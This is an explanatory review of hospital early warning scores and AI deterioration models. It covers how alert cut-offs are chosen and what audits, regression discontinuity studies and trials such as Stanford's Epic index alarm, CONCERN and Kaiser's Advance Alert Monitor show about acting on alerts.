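Many hospitals run software that recalculates a score for every inpatient, often several times an hour, and pages a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a cut-off. Most of these early warning scores cover general wards and predict deterioration, usually defined as transfer to intensive care or death within the next 12 or 24 hours, rather than death in the ICU. Audits of these scores apply only partly to intensive care, because ICU patients have already had the transfer that a ward score predicts. But wards and ICUs both have to choose a cut-off for a score that changes throughout the day.

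### Six scores at matched cut-offs

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient went from a ward to an ICU or died on a ward. Three scores add up points for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate: the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its successor NEWS2, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three are commercial AI products: eCART, the Rothman Index (on which a lower score is worse), and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's records software.

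Each score has its own scale, so Edelson and colleagues matched the cut-offs to those of NEWS. The moderate cut-off has about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5, and the high cut-off has about the same specificity as a NEWS of 7. The table's predictive values count every reading as a separate prediction for the next 24 hours, while the last two columns count each deteriorating patient once.

| Score | AUROC | Moderate cut-off: positive predictive value | High cut-off: positive predictive value | High cut-off: deteriorations found | High cut-off: median warning |
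|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% (at 94) | 23.3% (at 97) | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% (at 5) | 19.1% (at 7) | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% (at 6) | 15.8% (at 8) | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% (at 3) | 16.9% (at 4) | 64.9% | 5 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% (at 41) | 16.6% (at 24) | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 6.3% (at 41) | 14.5% (at 54) | 53.7% | 1 hour |

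eCART did best on every measure in the table. Edelson also works for AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so a comparison by an independent team would be welcome. The more surprising result is that NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better than two of the AI products. At the moderate cut-off, it flagged 6,170 fewer stays than the Epic index and still found 370 more deteriorations. Its lead over the Rothman Index is less clear, since their AUROCs are almost identical.

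Most alerts were false even with the best score. The moderate cut-off's predictive value overstates the risk in the moderate band, because it includes readings above the high cut-off. Between the two cut-offs, deterioration followed about 8% of eCART readings, 5% of NEWS readings and 4% of Epic readings.

The warning times also need careful interpretation. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations at its high cut-off, so its median warning time was zero, however early its other alerts came. The Epic index missed 46%, which mostly explains why its median was only one hour. At the moderate cut-offs, the median warning was 20 to 31 hours, but this was measured from the first alert of the stay. For a quarter of the deteriorations, a NEWS of 5 had first appeared more than 110 hours earlier, and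 an alert that old may have been unrelated to the deterioration.

Counting stays instead of readings can reverse the ranking of two scores. The high cut-off of the Rothman Index has a lower positive predictive value than that of NEWS when readings are counted (16.6% compared with 19.1%), but a higher one when stays are counted (27% compared with 22%), because it flagged far fewer patients. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in intensive care. They applied a sepsis prediction model trained on Boston patients to eight ICUs in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction, but 0.61 when they counted one prediction per patient, six hours before the sepsis began. The hourly figure in Boston had been 0.84. Do and colleagues also warn against judging a patient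 by the highest score of the stay, because a longer stay gives more chances for a high score.

### One model and many cut-offs

Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, audited the Epic index in eight Midwestern hospitals, where it ran for five months without staff seeing the scores. The index ranges from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. Epic trained it to predict both an escalation of care and death, and lets each hospital set a medium and a high cut-off.

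Byrd and colleagues say the best score for triggering action is unclear, and their results suggest why. Patients deteriorated within 12 hours after only 0.7% of readings. A cut-off low enough to catch half of those readings produced 48 alerts for each correct one. The index could reasonably reach a positive predictive value of at most 10%, and the cut-off that achieved this caught only 8% of the readings that preceded deterioration.

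Patients who scored about 64 on this index had a risk of roughly 5%, not 64%. This estimate comes from the F1 score, which was highest, at 9.3%, with a cut-off of 63.9. The true risk at such a cut-off is half the best F1. Part of the gap arises because Epic also trained the index to predict calls to emergency teams, which Byrd and colleagues could not count. They found that the index overestimated risk throughout.

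Stanford Hospital uses the same index for a live alarm. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients and chose a cut-off of 65, where sensitivity and positive predictive value both reached 20%. Researchers chose the other cut-offs in this table for their audits.

| Cut-off on the Epic index | Reason for the choice | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
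|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 (Byrd and colleagues) | Catch half of the readings before an event | 50% | 2% |
| 41 (Edelson and colleagues) | Match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 | 51% | 6% |
| 54 (Edelson and colleagues) | Match the specificity of a NEWS of 7 | 24% | 15% |
| 63.9 (Byrd and colleagues) | Highest F1 score | 11% | 8% |
| 65 (Stanford) | Equal sensitivity and predictive value | 20% | 20% |
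| 68.3 (Byrd and colleagues) | Make one alert in ten correct | 8% | 10% |

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports cut-offs of 60 and 69 from two other studies. The cut-off of 69 had a positive predictive value of 74% in patients with COVID-19.

The cut-offs differ mainly because some of the people who chose them wanted to miss few patients and others wanted few false alarms. Results at similar cut-offs differ for other reasons. Stanford looked for an escalation of care 6 to 18 hours ahead, while Byrd and colleagues looked for ventilator use, an ICU transfer or a death within 12 hours. A hospital that copied Stanford's cut-off of 65 might therefore not get the same 20% result.

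A ward cut-off would be even less useful in an ICU. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* reports a mean Epic score of 53.5 in patients who survived the 48 hours and 62.6 in those who died. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the "high" cut-off of 54 would flag about half of the survivors and 72% of the patients who died.

### A cut-off derived from nothing

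Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a prototype for cardiac intensive care. Every five minutes, it combines monitor readings, laboratory results and facts about the patient's care into a single predicted risk that, within 12 hours, the patient will die or be started on a ventilator or certain drugs that support the circulation. Boulanger tested the prototype on old records from a Boston hospital, where one of these events followed 4.4% of the five-minute windows.

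The prototype's settings contained a cut-off of 0.72, with a note that this value maximised F1, but Boulanger later found that nobody had derived it from data. Only 621 of 160,748 windows crossed it. These included 4.3% of the windows that preceded an event, and 12.9% of the patients who deteriorated had at least one alert. At an event rate of 4.4%, about half of the 621 alerts would have been correct, so staff who saw only the alerts might have thought the system was working well. Boulanger describes alerting too rarely as the failure "least likely to be noticed".

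Boulanger then worked out cut-offs from patients whom the models had not seen in training:

| Cut-off | Reason for the choice | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.153 | Highest F1 score | 35% | 28% |
| 0.037 | Catch 80% of windows before an event | 80% | 10% |
| 0.023 | Catch 90% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.012 | Catch 95% | 95% | 7% |

The new cut-off of 0.153 fits the theory because it is close to 0.156, half the best F1 score of 0.31. It implies that one true positive is worth 5.5 false alarms. Boulanger also calculates a cut-off directly from the judgement that a missed event is five times as bad as a false alarm, and gets 0.17. The two cut-offs are close only by coincidence, since Boulanger chose the ratio of five just as an illustration.

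Boulanger concludes that every hospital must derive its own cut-off, because a cut-off does not transfer between groups of patients. The 0.72 cut-off is weak evidence for this, because it had never suited any group. The conclusion is right for a cut-off that maximises F1, but a cut-off based on harms can transfer if the model stays calibrated and the harms are the same.

### Choosing by workload

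Hospitals that run their own models often choose a cut-off by first considering how many alerts staff can handle. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers at a children's hospital in Toronto show the clinical team what several cut-offs would mean in practice. In the paper's made-up example, a cut-off of 0.586 gives about 7 alerts a month, of which 54% are correct, and finds 19% of the events. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192 finds 75% of the events but gives about 49 alerts a month, of which 31% are correct. The team might prefer 7 alerts a month if each alert for a high risk of death leads straight to a visit from a scarce palliative care specialist, but 49 may be manageable if the patient's own doctors first check whether a visit is needed.

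Yan and colleagues also let the team choose a cut-off by the number needed to alert, which is the number of alerts for each correct one. This is an average over all patients above the cut-off, so it overstates the risk for those just above it. A target of three led to a cut-off of 0.182. If the predictions are calibrated, one in 5.5 patients at that cut-off will have the event. Under decision theory, the action should be worthwhile for those patients, so a team that would accept three alerts per event, but not five, should choose a higher cut-off.

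Other hospitals have let staff adjust the cut-offs by experience. *Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut that predicts a call to an emergency team, ICU admission or death in the next 24 hours. Doctors commented on the alerts every day until they agreed on stable cut-offs. The dashboard now shows patients in red if their risk is above 12% and in yellow if it is above 3%, or if it has risen quickly. In the test data, a cut-off of 6% had a sensitivity of 85% and a positive predictive value of 15%. By these figures, almost half of all patients would be above 6%, and even more above 3%. Colours that cover so many patients can help doctors decide whom to see first on their morning round, but would not work as an alarm.

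In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) chose high cut-offs for a hospital in Wigan, England, to reduce the number of alerts. On their model's unitless scale, a cut-off of 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 of 7, the level that triggers an emergency response, but they set amber at 50 and red at 80. In the test data, 60% of red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. The red cut-off misses some patients whom a cut-off of 20 would catch.

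A hospital can also reduce the number of alerts without changing the cut-off, by silencing repeats. DIHI, the health innovation institute at Duke University, reported in April 2026 on a model for step-down units that updates every 20 minutes and pages a nurse when a patient's risk is above the cut-off. After each page, the system sends no more about that patient for six hours. The nurses who receive the pages helped lengthen this period from the original four hours. A patient who stays above the cut-off all day can now cause four pages instead of six. But if a patient rises slightly above the cut-off and gets much worse an hour later, the system sends no second page until the six hours are up.

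Duke University Hospital's nurses get 8.7 pages a day. Duke plans to set separate cut-offs for "critical", "high" and "medium" at a smaller hospital in the same group, based on the model's results there and how many patients its nurses can see. The same predicted risk may then be "high" in one Duke hospital and "medium" in another.

### An alert budget for 20 beds

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, want the unit's staff to agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a model. In their example, a 20-bed ICU uses a score that updates six times a day, producing 120 readings daily. If 5% of readings cause an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of the six are false. If staff will tolerate at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be correct, no more than 2 of the 120 readings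 (1.7%) can be above the cut-off.

The budget also limits how much deterioration the unit can catch, because there are two ways to calculate the number of correct alerts:

alerts per day × positive predictive value = readings before an event per day × sensitivity

If a unit gets two alerts a day and one in three is correct, it gets 0.67 correct alerts a day. If 4.4% of readings precede an event, as in Boulanger's data, then 5.3 of the unit's 120 daily readings do, and the sensitivity is 0.67 / 5.3, or 13%. The share of deteriorating patients who get an alert could be higher, since each has about three readings in the 12 hours before the event, but it could not exceed 38% even if every correct alert were for a different patient. With a better model, more than one in three alerts could be correct, so two alerts a day could identify more of these patients.

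Where events are rarer, the unit may not find a cut-off that gives two alerts a day with one in three correct. In Edelson's ward data, deterioration followed about 1.1% of readings. At that rate, the unit would have 1.3 such readings a day and would need a sensitivity of 51% to meet both targets. At that sensitivity, eCART's positive predictive value was only 17%. It was still only 23% at eCART's high cut-off, so staff who insisted on one in three would need an even higher cut-off and would miss more patients.

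If Boulanger's prototype had to catch 90% of the windows before an event, it would produce 21.2 alerts per patient per day, many times the budget. Grouping the alerts into episodes reduces this to 2.1, which is still 42 a day for 20 patients. The arbitrary cut-off of 0.72 would produce about one grouped alert a day in the whole unit. That would probably satisfy the staff on both counts, but 87% of the patients who deteriorated would never have had an alert.

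### Whether workload is a good reason

A cut-off can therefore produce a manageable number of alerts and still do very little for patients. The number of nurses on a shift determines how many alerts they can answer, but doesn't affect how many patients would benefit. Martin-Loeches and Cai accept part of this objection. They stress that their figures are only an illustration and that a budget should also reflect the harm of missing a deterioration. They add that improving the model will not help if the reviews it prompts do not change patients' care.

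Workload is still a legitimate reason, because an unanswered alert doesn't help the patient. When staff can review only some patients, it also makes sense to review those ranked highest, as long as they have the most to gain. The audit by Byrd and colleagues casts some doubt on that condition. They reviewed the records of 50 patients who deteriorated and, for 43 of them, judged whether anyone could have prevented the deterioration. They judged that prevention was "clearly not" possible in 23 cases and "unlikely" in 16, leaving only four in which it was more plausible. The sample is small, and an earlier move to the ICU might help a patient even if nobody could prevent the deterioration. But if these proportions are typical, most correct alerts are for patients whose deterioration can no longer be prevented.

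Setting the cut-off to match the staff available can also hide a shortage of nurses. If a hospital halves the number of nurses who answer alerts and raises the cut-off to match, the remaining nurses are as busy as before and the alerts look more accurate, but more patients deteriorate without a visit. A cut-off based on the benefits and harms of a review would reveal the shortage, but the hospital would first need to know how much a review helps patients. The audits cannot measure this, so it has to be estimated from comparisons of patient outcomes, such as those at Stanford and the RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey.

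### A fixed cut-off in a changing hospital

Even a well-chosen cut-off can stop suiting a hospital as its patients change. In the Wigan data, 6.2% of the patients used to build the model deteriorated. The rate was 1.9% among patients from the following three months, whom Joshi and colleagues used to compare cut-offs, and 3.3% in the three months after that.

Boulanger trained the prototype on patients from 2008 to 2019 and tested its calibration on patients from 2020 to 2022. The share of windows with an event rose from 4.4% to 6.0%. The model ranked patients as well as before, but its average calibration error grew from about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. That error matters little at a cut-off of 15.3%, though it is almost as large as the 2.3% cut-off that gives 90% sensitivity. Refitting the last stage of the model to the newer patients removed nearly all of the error.

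Changes in care can shift the scores even when the patients stay the same. Boulanger identified the input that most influenced the prediction in each of 180 windows with a high predicted risk. In 38% it was the time since the patient entered the ICU, and in 22% it was the absence of a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If the unit started to test everyone's lactate, many predicted risks would change immediately. A developer can largely avoid this problem by removing all the inputs about care and record-keeping, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.007.

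Software can cause similar shifts. When Boulanger connected the prototype to OpenEMR, an open-source records system, temperatures arrived in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius and weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The nine vital signs came in a format the prototype did not recognise, so without a correction it would have treated them all as missing and still produced a risk score. Martin-Loeches and Cai expect trouble for models that use doctors' notes, because AI tools now write or summarise many of them. A model trained on human writing may give different results on the new text.

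The Toronto hospital checks for such changes every night. Its software compares the past month's data and predictions with those from the model's development, and the clinical team can decide in advance how low the sensitivity or predictive value may fall before someone adjusts the model. Yan and colleagues point out that the predictive value can also fall because the alerts help patients. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with an alert would deteriorate without the staff's response, which prevents 5 of those cases. The hospital would then record 15 correct alerts and 85 false ones, and the predictive value would drop from 20% to 15%. Raising the cut-off in response would take help away from some of the patients the team had been saving. In the Riyadh program, by contrast, doctors following the predictions could make them look better.

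### Who may change a cut-off

Often the hospital, rather than the developer, can change a cut-off, as Epic's customers and the clinical team in Toronto can. At Hartford, the developers keep the model fixed for six months before retraining it. Each retraining can change what a predicted risk of 12% means, so the doctors who chose the cut-offs would need to check them again.

Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend that every system have a named clinical owner, a record of its versions, regular checks for drift and an agreed procedure for switching it off. They also recommend a trial period in which staff do not see the alerts. These safeguards make as much sense for a new cut-off as for a new model. On Edelson's figures, raising the Epic index's cut-off from 41 to 54 would halve the index's sensitivity without any change to the model.

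In 2024, Edelson and colleagues reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if it uses health records to detect deterioration and alert staff. At that time, the FDA had cleared only two general warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index. It had not formally assessed the Epic index, which was the most widely available.

In the European Union, a warning score that needs outside certification as a medical device also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Martin-Loeches and Cai explain that such systems are subject to duties on risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Good documentation and logs should let an investigator find out which cut-off was in use on the day a patient deteriorated without an alert, although these duties do not specify where a hospital should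 set it.

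## What trials and natural experiments show about acting on a cut-off

Patients who set off an alert are sicker than those who do not, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the alert helped. Researchers need to compare patients at similar risk, only some of whom got the response. They can compare patients just above and just below a cut-off, wards randomly assigned to use the score or go without it, or patients in the same hospital before and after the alerts began. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general wards and deterioration scores, not from ICU mortality scores.

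### Just above and just below 65

A patient whose score on the Epic index peaks at 64.9 is about as ill as one who peaks at 65.1, and a small measurement error could have swapped their scores. If staff get an alert only when the score reaches 65, a sudden change in outcomes at that score is probably due to the alert. Testing for such a change is called regression discontinuity.

Few patients score very close to the cut-off of 65, so researchers take a wider window and fit a line to the outcomes on each side. Suppose the share of patients who get worse rises from 20% at a score of 58 to 30% just below 65, drops to 20% just above 65 and climbs back to 30% at 72. The lines meet the cut-off at 30% and 20%, so the alert is estimated to lower the share by 10 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, comparing the averages on the two sides would give 25% for both and miss the effect.

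Gallo, Shieh and colleagues used this method to study Stanford Hospital's live alarm in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. When a score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor got an alert asking them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, but they did not have to take any particular action. Four medical wards introduced the alerts during 2021 and had 9,938 patients by November 2022. The main analysis covers about 950 whose highest score was within 7 points of the cut-off. The outcome was escalation of care, meaning a transfer to the ICU, a cardiac arrest or a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to deteriorating ward patients.

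| Outcome | Estimated change at a score of 65, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of care | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| ICU transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The interval in the last row includes both a large benefit and a large harm, so the result does not rule out an effect of the alert on deaths.

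The main result also depends on the width of the window. A standard formula gave a width of about 6 points, but Gallo and colleagues thought an outlying value had distorted it and chose 7. With windows wider than 9 points, the interval includes zero. A wider window includes more patients, which should make the estimate more precise, so the estimated effect must shrink as the window widens. A curved fit with a window of about 10 points gave a fall of 14.3 points, so the straight lines may fit badly over a longer range.

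Other checks support the result. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, and patients on the two sides had similar ages and chronic illnesses. Before the alerts began, and on wards without them, escalations did not drop at 65.

The number of escalations is a weak outcome measure here. The alert already brings a nurse and a doctor together, so they may have less need to call the rapid response team even if the patient is no better. This could explain some of the fall in escalations.

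### Which way to move the cut-off

The estimate applies only to patients with scores of about 65. Gallo and colleagues point out that patients with much higher scores may be so obviously ill that an alert adds nothing, while those with much lower scores may be at too little risk to benefit.

For choosing a cut-off, however, the patients at the cut-off are the right ones to study, because benefit and harm should balance there. At 65, the alert prevented about one escalation for every 10 patients. If ten short meetings are less of a burden than one escalation, Stanford should lower the cut-off. The estimate does not show how far, because the benefit might disappear at 60 or continue down to 50. It is also imprecise, since the interval runs from one escalation prevented for every 5 patients to one for every 125.

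### Green, yellow and red

The CONCERN early warning system predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, mainly from how nurses document their work. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient might check vital signs every two hours when the ward requires checks every six (supplement to Rossetti 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). The system shows its prediction as a green, yellow or red icon on the staff's patient list. It does not page staff or require them to act.

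In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and ICUs in four American hospitals to show the system's icons or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units with the icons (95% interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icons and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

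These rates leave out some deaths because the analysis counted only the first bad event of each stay. In the preprint, the deaths, cardiac arrests, cases of sepsis, unplanned ICU transfers and live discharges add up exactly to the number of stays in each group. A patient who moved to the ICU unexpectedly and died there a week later therefore counts as a transfer, not a death. Unplanned transfers were 25% more likely with the icons, which could have moved some deaths out of the count.

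Another event came first in 2,089 stays with the icons and 2,083 without. If 15% of these patients later died in both groups, the crude reduction in the death rate would be 28% instead of 42%. That would still be a large benefit, but the 15% is hypothetical, and the actual percentage may differ between the groups. A count of all deaths before discharge would show the actual reduction.

Randomisation also left some imbalance. The group with icons had 9 ICUs, compared with 12 in the group without, and its patients had slightly more chronic illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences.

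In the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) expected yellow patients to benefit most. Staff usually already know that a red patient is deteriorating, whereas a yellow patient is at increased risk but may not yet show clear signs. This is a good argument for paying attention to the lower cut-off, but the preprint gives no results by colour. The supplement's reporting checklist marks methods for subgroup analyses as not applicable.

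The trial therefore supports showing the three colours together, but not either cut-off separately. The cut-offs were designed to limit how many patients get each colour, and the protocol gives two sets of targets: 20% to 25% yellow and 2% to 3% red, or 10% yellow and 2% red. The yellow band, from which the researchers expected the most, could thus be twice as large under the first set as under the second. A regression discontinuity analysis at the border between green and yellow might show whether the yellow icon helps, with the units without icons as a check.

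### Warnings from a heart tracing

Another trial tested a warning based on predicted death, which is closer to what an ICU mortality score provides. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. An AI model used each patient's electrocardiogram to estimate their risk of death. Doctors in the intervention group got a report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so it only just excludes no effect.

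Among patients with a high-risk ECG, the risk of death was 31% lower with the warnings, with an interval from 10% to 47%. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. One would also expect the benefit to be concentrated in flagged patients, since doctors got no warning about the others. This makes the result more credible than the subgroup result for drotrecogin alfa, a drug that patients on both sides of the cut-off received.

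Flagged patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, but the trial did not establish exactly how the warnings prevented deaths. Deaths from heart disease in the flagged group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a 93% reduction that looks implausibly large. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 44% to 99%, because it is based on few deaths.

The 31% is an average over everyone above the cut-off, so it gives little guidance on where the cut-off should be. For example, two hypothetical hospitals could have the same average benefit, with half of each hospital's alerts concerning patients just above the cut-off.

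| Patients | Deaths prevented per 100 alerts, hospital A | Deaths prevented per 100 alerts, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 1 | 9 |
| Far above the cut-off | 9 | 1 |
| All alerts | 5 | 5 |

Hospital B should probably lower its cut-off, because patients near the cut-off benefit greatly. Hospital A has little reason to lower its own, and might raise it if staff are overworked. If a trial reports only the last row, readers cannot tell the two hospitals apart.

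### Nineteen hospitals in turn

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in California between August 2016 and January 2019. The model estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned ICU transfer in the next 12 hours. It sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%, which implies that finding one such patient is worth 11.5 unnecessary reviews. This cut-off produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

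The alerts went to specially trained nurses in a remote centre and were never shown to ward staff. The remote nurses checked the patient's records and then contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who had no other patients to look after. The rapid response nurse assessed the patient and called the doctor, who could start treatment, arrange a transfer or ask for palliative care.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which the patient reached 8% before the hospital had joined the programme. Within 30 days of reaching the cut-off, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjusting for patient differences, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first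 group (interval 10% to 22%).

Kaiser drew lots for the order in which the first three hospitals started the programme and scheduled the other 16 by location and the availability of training teams. Although the order was not fully random, staggering the starts still helps, because a change that affected every hospital in the same month, such as a bad flu season, would not coincide with the start of the programme at each of them. Unadjusted mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals.

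Patients who never reached the cut-off provide another check. If care had improved for everyone, their risk of death should have fallen too, but it hardly changed (3% lower, with an interval from 7% lower to 2% higher). By contrast, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues in which mortality fell significantly among patients above the alert cut-offs, but also among those below them. Staff training or extra attention during the study could have helped both groups.

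In the Kaiser study, Escobar and colleagues counted patients as alive if their outcome was missing or not yet known. This weakens the result by favouring the alerts, because every hospital was using them by the end of the study, when some patients had less than 30 days of follow-up. The effect is probably small, since these patients were a small part of the total.

The other, more serious problem is that Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients got or how resuscitation orders changed. Care may have improved in a way they did not measure, such as how quickly a doctor arrived. They accept that a general change in the hospitals' culture could explain the lower mortality.

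### Before and after in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the same Epic index as Stanford. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group set its bands after testing produced too many alerts: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. Unlike Stanford's alerts, red alerts go straight to the phones of the rapid response team rather than to the patient's own nurse or doctor. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software withholds the alert if the patient already has ICU-level care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

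RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while ICU transfers did not increase significantly. Comparing two periods cannot prove that earlier visits prevent unnecessary transfers, as Pennic claims, because other things changed between them. For example, the group was finishing its move to Epic's records software in 2024, the year the alerts reached all its hospitals.

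From the published figures, the patients seem to have changed too. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the adjusted reduction was 18%. The later patients were therefore at somewhat lower risk to begin with, and the adjustment may not have captured all of the difference. One possible reason is the Will Rogers phenomenon. If training led nurses to take measurements more often, more patients would briefly score 60 and join the high-risk group, which would lower the group's mortality even if no additional patients survived.

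The extra visits alone are unlikely to explain the result. An 18% reduction in the odds means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while calls increased by 12.2 per 100. If the benefit came only from these extra calls, more than a quarter of them would need to have saved a life. Earlier visits to patients who would have been visited anyway may account for some of the benefit. RWJBarnabas attributes the lower mortality to a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts.

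### A prognosis without a cut-off

Doctors can also receive a patient's predicted risk without a cut-off. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes SUPPORT, a large American trial in patients with life-threatening illnesses, almost half of whom died within six months. Doctors received estimates of their patients' chance of surviving to each day up to six months. A trained nurse also talked to patients, families and staff about prognosis, pain and the treatment that patients wanted.

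The trial aimed to improve decisions near the end of life, not to prevent deaths. None of its five main outcomes improved among 4,804 patients at five teaching hospitals. For example, doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders earlier or more often, and patients who died had spent about as long in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma as those in the control group. The ratio of this time between the groups was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07, so a large reduction in it is unlikely.

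SUPPORT gives reason not to assume that an accurate prognosis will change care. It does not show that a risk band would have worked better, because no group received one. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* discusses eleven explanations for the failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses too readily, that the information was badly presented and that usual care was not seriously flawed. The lack of an instruction to act is not enough to explain the failure, because CONCERN's icons required no action and mortality was lower in the units that had them.

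### The model, the cut-off and the response

A warning system combines a model, a cut-off and a response, and the studies that found favourable results tested all three together. The results are more consistent for deaths than for the use of intensive care.

| System | Patients compared | Risk of death | Use of intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, alert at 65 | Just above and just below the cut-off | No clear change | Fewer transfers, possibly by chance |
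| CONCERN icons | In units with and without icons | 36% lower, counting only first events | 25% higher risk of unplanned transfer |
| ECG warnings | Flagged, with and without a warning | 31% lower | More intensive care |
| Kaiser, alert at 8% | Above the cut-off, with and without the programme | 16% lower | 9% lower risk of admission |
| RWJBarnabas, alert at 60 | Above the cut-off, before and after | 18% lower odds | No significant increase in transfers |

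An ICU transfer or a rapid response call can mean that the response came too late to prevent deterioration, or in time to treat it. The Stanford study counted rapid response calls as failures, while RWJBarnabas wanted more of them. The RWJBarnabas alerts might therefore look harmful if judged by Stanford's main outcome. Deaths are a better measure, but they are rarer, so a study needs far more patients to detect a difference.

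A hospital could isolate the effect of responding to alerts by keeping the model and cut-off the same and hiding the alerts from some staff. The Kaiser study comes close to this, but it cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the extra nurses who answered them. The same nurses might have saved as many lives by visiting patients the ward staff were worried about. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits both the software and the way its staff worked together. A senior author on the New Jersey study went further, saying that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study cannot support that claim because it had no group with the partnership but without the algorithm.

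Two studies that Escobar and colleagues summarise suggest that an alert alone is not enough. Kollef and colleagues randomly assigned patients to have alerts sent to a rapid response team or not. Patients whose alerts were sent had shorter stays, but ICU admissions and deaths did not change. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score and also found no change in ICU admissions or deaths. Nurses largely ignored the score, and staff were frustrated by too many alerts. A different cut-off or a different response to the alerts might have helped.

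The effect of a response can also vary with risk. Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, studied 4,596 ward patients using an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects whether a patient gets a treatment but has no other influence on the outcome. The number of free ICU beds that day might be one example. ICU transfer reduced deaths within 28 days more in patients with an early warning score above 6 and in those over 75. This supports using a high score to prompt a transfer. The study did not assess other responses, such as a checklist, and the benefit of transfer could still shrink among the very sickest.

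### Testing the cut-off itself

None of these studies randomly assigned patients or wards to different cut-offs or tested a prompt that appears when an ICU mortality score passes a cut-off. CONCERN included 21 ICUs, but its main results combine them with the wards.

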